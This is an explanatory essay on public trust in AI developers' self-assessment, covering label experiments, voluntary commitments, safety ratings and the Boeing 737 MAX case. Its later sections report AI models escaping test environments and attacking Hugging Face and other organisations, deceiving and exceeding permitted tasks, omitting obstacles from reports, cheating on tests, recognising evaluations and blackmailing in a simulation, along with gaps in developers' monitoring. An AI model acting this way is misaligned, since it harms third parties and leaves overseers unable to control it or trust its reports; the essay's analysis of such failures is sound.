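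Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about AI labels for *Bridging the Communication Gap* and also found mixed preferences between self-certification and third-party certification. So there is decent evidence that a company's own certificate does worse than a government's, but little evidence that people prefer certification by an outside firm to certification by the developer.

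### How much a label changes trust

Other researchers have compared trust in labelled and unlabelled AI without varying who awards the label. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, had 302 Swiss adults rate their trust in two uses of AI from 0 to 100. Each participant picked one low-stakes use, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis or hiring. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark that companies can obtain after outside auditors check a product against 35 criteria. Participants rated the same two uses again, assuming the AI had the label.

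With a label, trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points, respectively. Scharowski and colleagues call these effects small to medium, which is fair when they are measured against how much individuals' ratings moved. Measured against the much larger differences between people, the gains were only 0.18 to 0.30 standard deviations. People still trusted high-stakes AI with a label less than low-stakes AI without one.

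The study had no comparison group that gave two ratings without seeing the label in between. People who have just answered a series of questions about a label can guess what the researchers hope to find, and some will answer accordingly. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of asking about it.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing the label to some people and not to others. Most of their participants judged MyJob, a fictional AI system that screens job applications. In the first experiment, with 128 people, a label for "trustworthy AI" raised the intention to use MyJob by 1.10 points on a 7-point scale. In the second, with 232, a simple label raised it by 2.21 points and a more detailed one by 2.46.

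These effects are very large, and the third experiment suggests that they are overestimates. Its 846 participants were chosen to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. The same detailed label on the same hiring system raised participants' intention to use it by about 0.7 points, less than a third of the earlier figure. The effect on trust in the system's competence fell from 2.63 points to about 0.8.

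The first two samples were recruited through social media and direct messages. Most participants were young and lived in Germany, and some may have known the researchers. In the third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told people when a system had no certificate, which should have increased the label's advantage. The smaller figure, 0.7 points, is the better guide to how a label might affect the public, and it is still a substantial effect.

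Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether labels matter more when the stakes are high. Scharowski and colleagues found somewhat larger gains from labels for high-stakes uses, and 63% of their Swiss participants said they would prefer a label for those uses. De Almeida and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect of labels between a system that judges job applicants and one that recommends songs. The evidence from De Almeida and colleagues is stronger on this point because they assigned the stakes at random, while the Swiss participants chose which uses to rate.

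### Reassurance beyond what a mark covers

MyJob didn't exist, so no one had audited it. The researchers told participants that a specialist foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system, so it was reasonable for them to trust the system more. But the result means that a worthless label would raise trust just as much if people believed a similar story about it.

A genuine mark can also mislead people if they assume it covers more than the auditors checked. The best-known example is the padlock in a web browser, one of the marks that the British focus groups relied on. The padlock shows that the connection is encrypted, so others on the network can't read what passes between the browser and the website, but it doesn't show that the people running the website are honest. A fraudster can encrypt the connection to a fake bank's website and still steal the passwords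 that victims enter there.

Google's Chrome team reported in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that only 11% of study participants understood precisely what the padlock icon meant. Nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, also displayed it. The encryption worked as intended, but what people inferred from the icon was a problem. Google replaced it in Chrome with a neutral settings symbol later that year.

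Something similar may have happened with the Swiss label. Its criteria cover security, data protection, reliability of service and fair treatment of users, but not how often the AI is right. Some of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed the omission. One wanted proof that an AI was right 99% of the time rather than 80%, and some warned that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust". Yet in the survey, median trust rose for every use, including medical diagnosis, where a correct answer presumably matters most to the patient. Part of that rise may be justified, since patients also care what happens to their records.

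Two other survey answers suggest that people's trust extends beyond what a label covers. Of the 302 participants, 214 said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had the label, but only 167 agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. So at least 47 people said they would be more likely to accept the decision without agreeing that the label addressed their concerns.

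Adding detail to a label may not help people, even if it raises their trust. De Almeida and colleagues' detailed label, which listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, raised trust in MyJob's competence by 0.55 points more than the simple label did. The list showed what the certifier claimed to have considered, but it contained no test results. Such headings can also be unclear. In the Swiss study, 11 of the 12 interviewees correctly guessed roughly what "security" would cover, but only two did so for "fair user interaction".

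De Almeida and colleagues found that people trusted an unlabelled system less after seeing a labelled one. This effect is useful if the unlabelled product failed an audit or its maker avoided one, but it is unfair to a developer that tests carefully and hasn't paid for a certificate. It also gives companies a reason to get a label, even an uninformative one.

### Messages that serve their sender

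Distrust of a company's favourable verdict on its own product fits older research on persuasion. In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) studied how people explain why a speaker takes a position. Participants read a message in favour of protecting the environment. Information about the speaker's background or audience led some to expect that position and others to expect a pro-business one. The message was more persuasive to those who had expected a pro-business position, and they thought the speaker less biased.

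When a factory owner tells a business audience that his factory is clean, the statement is weak evidence because he has an interest in making it whether or not it is true. His interests can't explain an admission that the factory is polluting the river, so the most likely explanation is that the admission is true.

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken also distinguished two biases that listeners may suspect in a speaker: a knowledge bias, where the speaker's own view of the facts is distorted, and a reporting bias, where the speaker knows the facts but isn't willing to state them. People may suspect an AI developer of either. Its staff may believe a model is safe because they have spent a year building it, or they may have doubts that the company prefers not to publish. Rules that force a company to disclose its results address reporting bias but do little about knowledge bias.

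In *The Determinants of Trust and Credibility in Environmental Risk Communication* (1997), Richard Peters, Vincent Covello and David McCallum examined trust in organisations that inform the public about environmental risks. They found that concern and care for people mattered most for trust in industry, while knowledge and expertise mattered most for trust in citizen groups. They concluded that an organisation gains the most trust by defying the negative stereotype people have of it. An industrial firm gains less by seeming expert, because people already assume that it is.

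For AI developers, this suggests that adding technical detail to a system card would raise trust less than evidence that the company had put the public ahead of a sale. But the 1997 study was a survey, and people who already trusted a firm may have been more likely to describe it as caring. The study therefore shows that the two beliefs are correlated, but it doesn't establish that showing concern creates trust.

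Blösser and Weihrauch similarly explain their results by "anti-profit beliefs", the tendency to underrate the good that profit-seeking can do for society. They didn't measure these beliefs, so the explanation remains a guess. Their results fit the idea only partly, because a commercial auditor makes no money from selling the AI it certifies but did no better than the company.

### When a company publishes a bad result about its own model

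Neither persuasion study concerned AI companies, but if their findings carry over, people should believe a developer more readily when it reports that its model did badly. OpenAI, for example, published Gray Swan's less flattering results on prompt injection alongside its own. A reader who expected only good news has some reason to think that OpenAI is reporting honestly. The disclosure is weaker evidence that OpenAI's staff were right to think the result good enough for release.

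One reason to doubt that the effect would be strong is that it depends on a bad result looking damaging to the company, and in AI it may not. A developer that announces its model can find and exploit unknown security flaws is admitting a danger, but also advertising the model's capability. The Americans who think AI companies propose rules mainly for their own benefit could easily dismiss a frightening test result as marketing. An ordinary failure, such as a model giving poor health advice, is harder to dismiss that way.

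Readers also can't see what a company has left out. A developer could admit a few harmless faults and gain credibility for everything else in the report. An admission is good evidence of the fault admitted, but much weaker evidence that the rest of the report is complete.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to this situation, although its main subject was human-like language about AI. The 815 US participants read different articles. Four groups read neutral explanations of AI, and a fifth read warnings of severe harm. One warning was a report by Anthropic that its own model, Claude, threatened in a simulation to reveal an executive's affair, and that other companies' models behaved similarly.

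Hou and colleagues asked how far testing an AI system can achieve various aims, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "to a very large extent". Before the reading, the questions were about eliminating flaws, preventing break-ins and preventing harm to people. Afterwards, they were about preventing harmful use, false statements and unexpected outcomes. A change within one group could therefore come from the different questions rather than the reading, so comparing the groups is safer.

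In the four groups that read neutral articles, average confidence in testing rose by 0.13 to 0.27 steps on the scale, and human-like wording made no clear difference. In the group that read the warnings, confidence fell by 0.32 steps. The warnings lowered confidence by about half a step compared with the neutral articles.

Bad news about AI can evidently make people doubt what testing can do, but this is separate from whether they trust the company that publishes it. Someone might think better of Anthropic for describing Claude's blackmail and still conclude that tests can't make such models safe. Hou and colleagues didn't ask about trust in Anthropic, and participants read its report together with two other alarming articles, so the experiment can't show what effect the company's admission had on its own. A useful experiment would give people the same bad result under a developer's name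 and under an outside laboratory's, then ask how much they believed it and what they thought of each source.

### Voluntary action and support for regulation

People may discount a company's claims and still want less regulation once companies take some action. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments on environmental regulation with voters, activists and government officials for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). All three groups were less inclined to seek stricter government regulation after learning that firms had adopted fairly modest voluntary programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

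Activists and officials also responded, which is striking because they know more about industry's motives than most voters do. Their response may still be reasonable. If companies have already removed part of the pollution, a law would achieve less but might cost about as much. However, a modest programme may prevent a law that would have done considerably more good.

AI developers have many voluntary measures of this kind, including safety frameworks, system cards and the White House accord. By analogy, these could weaken demand for compulsory outside checks, especially if all the leading companies adopt them. An industry-wide accord would then affect opinion more than one company's unusually strict policy, even if that policy did more for safety.

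The analogy between voluntary pollution programmes and AI companies' safety promises is imperfect. Voters can often understand what a pollution programme promises, such as lower emissions. A promise to test a model is vaguer, and many people assume that companies do this anyway, so it may not change their minds much. But people who can't judge whether a promise is adequate may give companies too much credit for it.

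The accord allows a partial test of the theory, because Quinnipiac measured support for independent safety standards just before the signing and could ask the same question again. A fall in support would fit the theory, but a repeat poll couldn't establish the cause because so much else was happening in AI. An experiment could isolate the accord's effect better by describing it to half of the respondents before asking all of them about regulation.

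### Hypothetical choices and online samples

None of the participants in the AI label experiments had to give anything up for a certified product, such as money, time or a service that their friends used. Researchers also showed them the label and explained it. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a certificate once they have noticed it, but the British focus groups suggest that many buyers will never notice one.

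People in online experiments also tend to work quickly. Blösser and Weihrauch's participants finished the whole questionnaire in under nine minutes on average, including the clip, the text on standards and ratings for eight uses of AI. That is enough time to form a first impression, but perhaps not to work out how a self-declaration differs from an audit.

Both British samples came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they share the weaknesses of the volunteer panels used for many polls. Hou and colleagues also used Prolific and note that its participants are usually unrepresentative in age and education. In their sample, 61% were under 40 and 89% had used a chatbot.

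Researchers can observe real purchases instead. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes an experiment with 152,634 users of a car-selling website in Asia, where vehicles cost about $62,000 on average. For nine months, the researchers varied whether summaries of reviews carried a label attributing them to AI or to a human editor, and tracked purchases and appointments with dealers. The labels only identified the author and didn't certify anything, but researchers could use the same method to show some buyers a developer's own assurance and others a report from an outside assessor.

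Even real purchases would mainly show whether buyers think a product is safe enough for themselves, and would reveal little about how they judge its risks to other people. If a frontier model helps an attacker break into a hospital's computers, the patients may never have used the model or seen its label.

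## What company self-assessment has caught and missed

Sixteen AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models in-house, but by the end of 2024 only seven had published enough to show that they did: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments they signed in 2023 and 2024. The public's assumption that developers test their products is easier to support for the biggest companies than for the rest of the industry.

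### Eight promises to the White House

The commitments are short and loosely worded, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers then scored every company on every indicator, a total of 480 decisions, using only what the company had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the team awarded about half of the available points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time.

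OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%. Apple, which signed last, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
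| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

Some of these averages are misleading. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, so they could earn the points for marking such content without doing anything. In public reporting, all 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which helps to sell the models, but only five published safety evaluations.

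Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model. The study gives two average scores for the commitment to protect weights because Palantir, a software company, gets zero in the text but full marks in the charts. Under either average, this commitment scores lowest.

A low score there doesn't prove that a company left its weights unguarded. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything, and describing security measures in detail may help attackers. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether a company had done nothing or had done the work without disclosing it. But they point out that each indicator on weights had been met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more at little risk.

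The scoring was lenient in other places. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Companies sometimes judged themselves generously too. Salesforce counted its rewards for reporting software flaws towards its commitment, without specifying that they covered its AI systems.

These results are nearly two years old, but there is no clear sign that companies have since become more open. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025. University researchers produce the index by scoring developers on what they publish about their main models. Part of the fall came from the researchers adding harder questions and new companies.

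### Ratings by outside experts

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published the latest broad rating of developers' safety practices, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. On a scale where 4 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66 overall, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed.

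The grades depend on the panel's values as well as on the evidence. Reviewers chose their own weights, and the Future of Life Institute publishes only the averages. The reviewers also marked companies down for military work, which might not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a company tests its chatbot properly. Still, the top three companies got no better than a C+ for risk assessment, the part of the index closest to self-assessment, and no company got more than a D+ for its preparations against existential risk.

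The panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and used a variety of outside testers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. By then OpenAI's agents had already begun the behaviour that led to the July attack on Hugging Face, but the panel had no way of knowing. Experts who rely on what companies publish or choose to tell them will usually miss problems the companies haven't noticed themselves.

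The panel did identify a related weakness. In advice published the same month as the attack, it recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff used it widely.

A newer rating tests the models directly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, the company whose attacks on Astra appear in OpenAI's system card, has launched a public tracker with 17 tests. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a good score in 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. Two other Google models were the best at resisting hidden instructions, so a single grade for each company would not show this difference between its models. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings, although it also works with developers.

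### Two decisions that held OpenAI back

OpenAI rated its own model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity and disclosed the rating before release, although the conclusion was inconvenient for the company. It had rated earlier models one level lower. In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, 25 days after it first applied extra controls to the model because of that suspicion.

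The testing behind the decision was fairly careful. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known security flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. So OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. A company that wanted a lower rating could have used the same worry to discard the perfect score without running a second test.

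The rating also had drawbacks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical model needs strong safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training, a longer hold on its largest planned run, and monitoring that uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work it monitors. OpenAI took some of these steps in response to the Hugging Face attack, so they weren't all due to the rating. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the new safeguards could interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

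However, OpenAI also decided that these safeguards were good enough, and began releasing Astra two days after confirming the rating. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the framework and recommends which safeguards to require. The AI Safety Index called for OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override that group.

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests showed the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its permitted task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority or on telling users what it had done.

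Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. OpenAI therefore held back a product that customers would probably have found more useful, just before its developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a rival. That decision is hard to reconcile with the view that a company will always clear its own product.

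OpenAI was under outside pressure, though. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to be cautious, because another incident could cost it more than a late release. The decision shows that internal tests can stop a launch, but it doesn't show that they would have stopped this one without that pressure.

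It's also unclear what OpenAI fixed before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks later. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short. GPT-6.2 may well be much better than the shelved GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't tell without comparable results for both. A company's decision not to release a model can therefore be harder to check than a release, which comes with a system card.

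OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so good results are less reassuring, whoever runs the test.

### Breaches that internal checks missed

Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that the company had detected an intrusion earlier that week by an autonomous AI system, which had reached some internal datasets and login credentials. OpenAI (2026) published its own announcement five days later. Hundreds of its agents had left a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face.

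OpenAI had been investigating too, but more slowly. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, describes how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the attack, according to the technical account OpenAI published on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. The agents had also got into other outside systems.

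OpenAI had monitoring that might have caught this, but the company focused it on the work it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every training run and test in which a model could use tools. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, its safeguards on customers' use of its models were stronger than those on its own use. The assessment in a system card mostly covers whether a model is fit for release, so it can be sound even when the company's internal training and testing are unsafe.

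After the attack, OpenAI built a test that gave models a chance to attack the systems around a task instead of completing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The test is useful, and a similar one in the spring could have revealed the danger, but OpenAI designed it only after learning from an attack what to look for.

OpenAI asked two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, and they published 91 pages, more than twice the length of OpenAI's own report. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not May and June, when OpenAI could have acted on the warning signs, so the public has to rely mainly on the company's own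 account of those months.

Anthropic announced similar failures on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the breaches itself, but at least three months after the earliest tests, which took place in April. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, whose failures may have prompted Anthropic to review its old tests, although that is only a guess from the dates.

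OpenAI's containment failed again after it strengthened its controls, but the company seems to have become better at detecting such failures. In August it described new barriers meant to keep risky research work off the internet. In September, an agent in training got through a gap in its network restrictions. This time OpenAI noticed, stopped the run and paused similar work on its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access.

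### Choosing the set-up and changing the threshold

Whoever runs a test can change the result considerably without changing the model. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the information available to the model. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other companies' models.

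ARC-AGI-3 measures capability, not safety, and neither score is wrong. The first is more useful for comparing models, and the second for knowing what Astra can do with the best available support. A developer gains from the set-up that gives the higher score when it is advertising a model, but from the weaker set-up when it is testing for dangerous abilities, because a low score keeps the model below the threshold. A difference of 37 points would be enough to move a model across many thresholds, and readers of a system card rarely see the result that the other set-up would have produced.

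Developers can weaken their promises as well as reword their thresholds. Anthropic previously pledged in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

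The reason was competition, as the title suggests. The argument has some force because if a careful developer stops alone, a company that takes fewer precautions will produce the same dangerous abilities slightly later, and the careful developer will lose its influence over the industry. A policy written for much weaker models may also contain mistakes that a company should be able to correct.

But every leading developer can make this argument about the others. The AI Safety Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cite competitors' conduct. If each will stop only when it is comfortably ahead, none will stop in a close race. Anthropic would presumably also judge for itself whether its lead was significant. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes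 the voluntary system as eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, went further and said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That doesn't quite fit what happened in September, when OpenAI shelved a model even though it had weakened its pledge. But when a company holds back without having promised to, the decision is entirely its own, and nobody outside can point to a broken rule if it chooses to release next time.

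### Motives and competence

Participants in the British focus groups objected to developers' motives but mostly took their technical ability for granted. The breaches suggest that developers' ability was also a reason for concern.

Anthropic's misconfigured tests look like plain failures of competence, because the company gained nothing from breaking into three organisations. The same is largely true of the attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI lost weeks of training and was greatly embarrassed, and no executive would have allowed the attack had they foreseen it. OpenAI called it a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop.

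The warning signs are harder to classify as failures of competence or of motive. Missing a sign is a failure of competence, but a company may fail to act on a known one because it is hurrying, and competition gives it a commercial reason to hurry. Monitoring is also expensive, so a developer saves money by doing less of it, though nothing OpenAI has published shows that it reasoned this way. If a company is poorly equipped to notice a danger because it chose to spend its money elsewhere, its lack of competence is partly the result of a motive.

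The weakened pledges fit the public's suspicion better. The companies understood their promises and had the staff to keep them, but changed them when keeping them might have let a rival get ahead. Even this evidence isn't conclusive, because leaders who sincerely believed that pausing alone would make the world less safe would make the same change.

The two decisions that held OpenAI back count against the most cynical view, but OpenAI still controlled what outsiders could examine after the attack. The Record noted that OpenAI did not say in its first statement what data its agent had accessed or for how long. A company may leave out such details because it doesn't yet know them, because its lawyers advise it to, or because they look bad, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

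These cases don't show how often self-assessment works. Most successes never become public, because staff usually fix the faults that internal tests find before anyone hears of them. Failures go uncounted when neither the developer nor the victim notices them, or when both keep quiet. OpenAI has said that its review of past tests could uncover more incidents, so even the company doesn't know the total. A small charity or local clinic might not have noticed an attack like the one on Hugging Face. That attack came to light within days because the victim was a technology company that could detect the intrusion and was willing to announce it.

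## Whether public distrust counts against self-assessment

People can be wrong to distrust a competent assessor, so polls alone don't show that self-assessment is a bad policy. The main arguments for linking distrust to policy concern legitimacy (who has the right to accept a risk), reliability (whose results deserve belief) and adoption (how much technology goes unused because of distrust), and they lead to quite different conclusions.

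### Legitimacy and the right to accept a risk

The argument from legitimacy runs as follows:

- Frontier AI exposes people to serious risks, including people who never use it.
- People exposed to a serious risk should have a say in who decides whether it is acceptable.
- Most of them reject an arrangement in which the developer alone decides.
- Therefore the developer's decision lacks standing with the people it affects.

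Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) also warn, in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, that governance which ignores what people think risks "losing legitimacy and effectiveness". Governance can lose legitimacy and still be effective, since an unfair arrangement can work smoothly for years if few people notice it.

There is fairly little evidence that people would resist self-assessment. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) gives the example of genetically modified organisms, whose market is still small in many countries because of negative public perceptions. Shoppers can refuse to buy modified food, but people can't opt out of a cyberattack that someone else carries out with an AI model, so they would have to resist self-assessment through votes, protests or planning objections. They might not resist at all, because modest voluntary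 programmes were enough to reduce the demand for regulation in environmental experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz.

A common reply to the legitimacy argument is that most respondents know little about testing. Many also have no opinion, like the 56% who couldn't choose between Anthropic and the government in the Verasight poll. Dreksler, Law and colleagues warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025) that survey results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing.

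These are good reasons not to use polls to settle technical questions, such as which test of biological knowledge a developer should run. They matter less in deciding who should judge. A house buyer who knows nothing about damp can sensibly refuse to rely on the seller's surveyor, because she only needs to know that the seller is paying him.

A more serious difficulty for the legitimacy argument is that a poll lacks the authority of a vote. If a parliament debated self-assessment and chose it, the arrangement would have some legitimacy even if most people disliked it, as many unpopular taxes do. The argument is therefore strongest against voluntary self-assessment, which companies adopt without the approval of an elected body. Even then, voters can punish a government for encouraging companies to police themselves.

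The argument also applies only to what people object to. In July 2023, 82% of US voters agreed that tech executives can't be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves. But in an international survey from October 2022, also cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 64% thought industry should regulate AI applications, nearly as many as the 67% who chose government and existing regulators. Co-regulation had the most support, at 70%. People who want industry to share in regulating AI are unlikely to object to companies running tests.

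### Reliability and the conflict of interest

The argument from reliability doesn't need polls:

- An assessor who gains from a favourable result is more likely to reach one, whether or not the product deserves it.
- Developers gain from favourable results about their own models.
- Outsiders usually can't see enough to correct for this.
- Therefore a developer's favourable verdict is weaker evidence than the same verdict from an equally competent assessor with nothing to gain.

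Public distrust adds no evidence of its own against self-assessment. The conclusion would still hold if 90% of the public trusted developers completely. The focus groups reached the same conclusion because they had noticed the conflict of interest.

The words "equally competent" matter because outsiders are often less competent than the company's own assessors. This table uses invented numbers to show how motive and access trade off, assuming that 80 of every 100 new models are safe enough to release.

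| Assessor | Safe models passed | Unsafe models passed | Chance that a passed model is safe | Chance that a failed model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 99% | 60% | 87% | 91% |
| Outsider with full access | 95% | 20% | 95% | 80% |
| Outsider with little access | 90% | 70% | 84% | 43% |

The developer passes 79.2 of the 80 safe models and 12 of the 20 unsafe ones, so 87% of the models it passes are safe. An impartial outsider with full access does better than the developer, but one who sees very little does worse, despite having no reason to be lenient. When the developer fails its own model, its verdict is the most believable of the three because it goes against the developer's own interest.

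Defenders of self-assessment can therefore accept that the conflict of interest is real and still argue that developers' access and expertise outweigh it. They can also argue that outside approval would be too slow for AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) typically takes five to eight years to approve a new aircraft design, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks apart.

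They can also argue that liability and reputation keep developers honest. A company that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to test well, but it has no financial reason to count harm beyond what it can lose. A check that costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one in a thousand is worth $50 million to society on average. It's worth only $5 million to a company with $5 billion to lose, so a company that cares only about money will skip it. The largest developers have far more to lose, so this gap would exist only for enormous harms, but those are the harms their safety frameworks are meant to prevent. Liability also requires a court to trace the harm to the model.

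### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers have long done much of their own certification under a regulator. The FAA delegates some of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the FAA while the manufacturer pays them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that regulators around the world delegate this way to use manufacturers' knowledge of their products. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

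The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. Faulty readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Much of what happened inside Boeing supports the reliability argument. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and found the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition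 to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the employees representing the FAA agreed.

Boeing surveyed these representatives itself in 2016. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Feeling pressure doesn't prove that anyone gave in to it. Congress learned of the survey from a whistleblower, which suggests that Boeing wasn't eager to share the results.

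Penalties did little to offset the pressure. Boeing had paid $12 million to settle earlier safety and quality cases, and would owe up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. The initial payment was about 0.015% of the more than $80 billion in gross profit Boeing made during the years when most of the violations occurred, though gross profit leaves out many costs and so overstates what Boeing had to spare. Boeing also had a valuable reputation to protect, and the crashes damaged it badly. Concern for its reputation probably failed to prevent them because the people making the decisions didn't expect a crash.

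The record also supports the reply that insiders know most. One of Boeing's representatives asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS malfunction. In 2016, one raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, which turned out to be central to both crashes. People at Boeing had identified the danger more than two years before the first crash, but the warning never reached anyone outside the company with the power to act on it.

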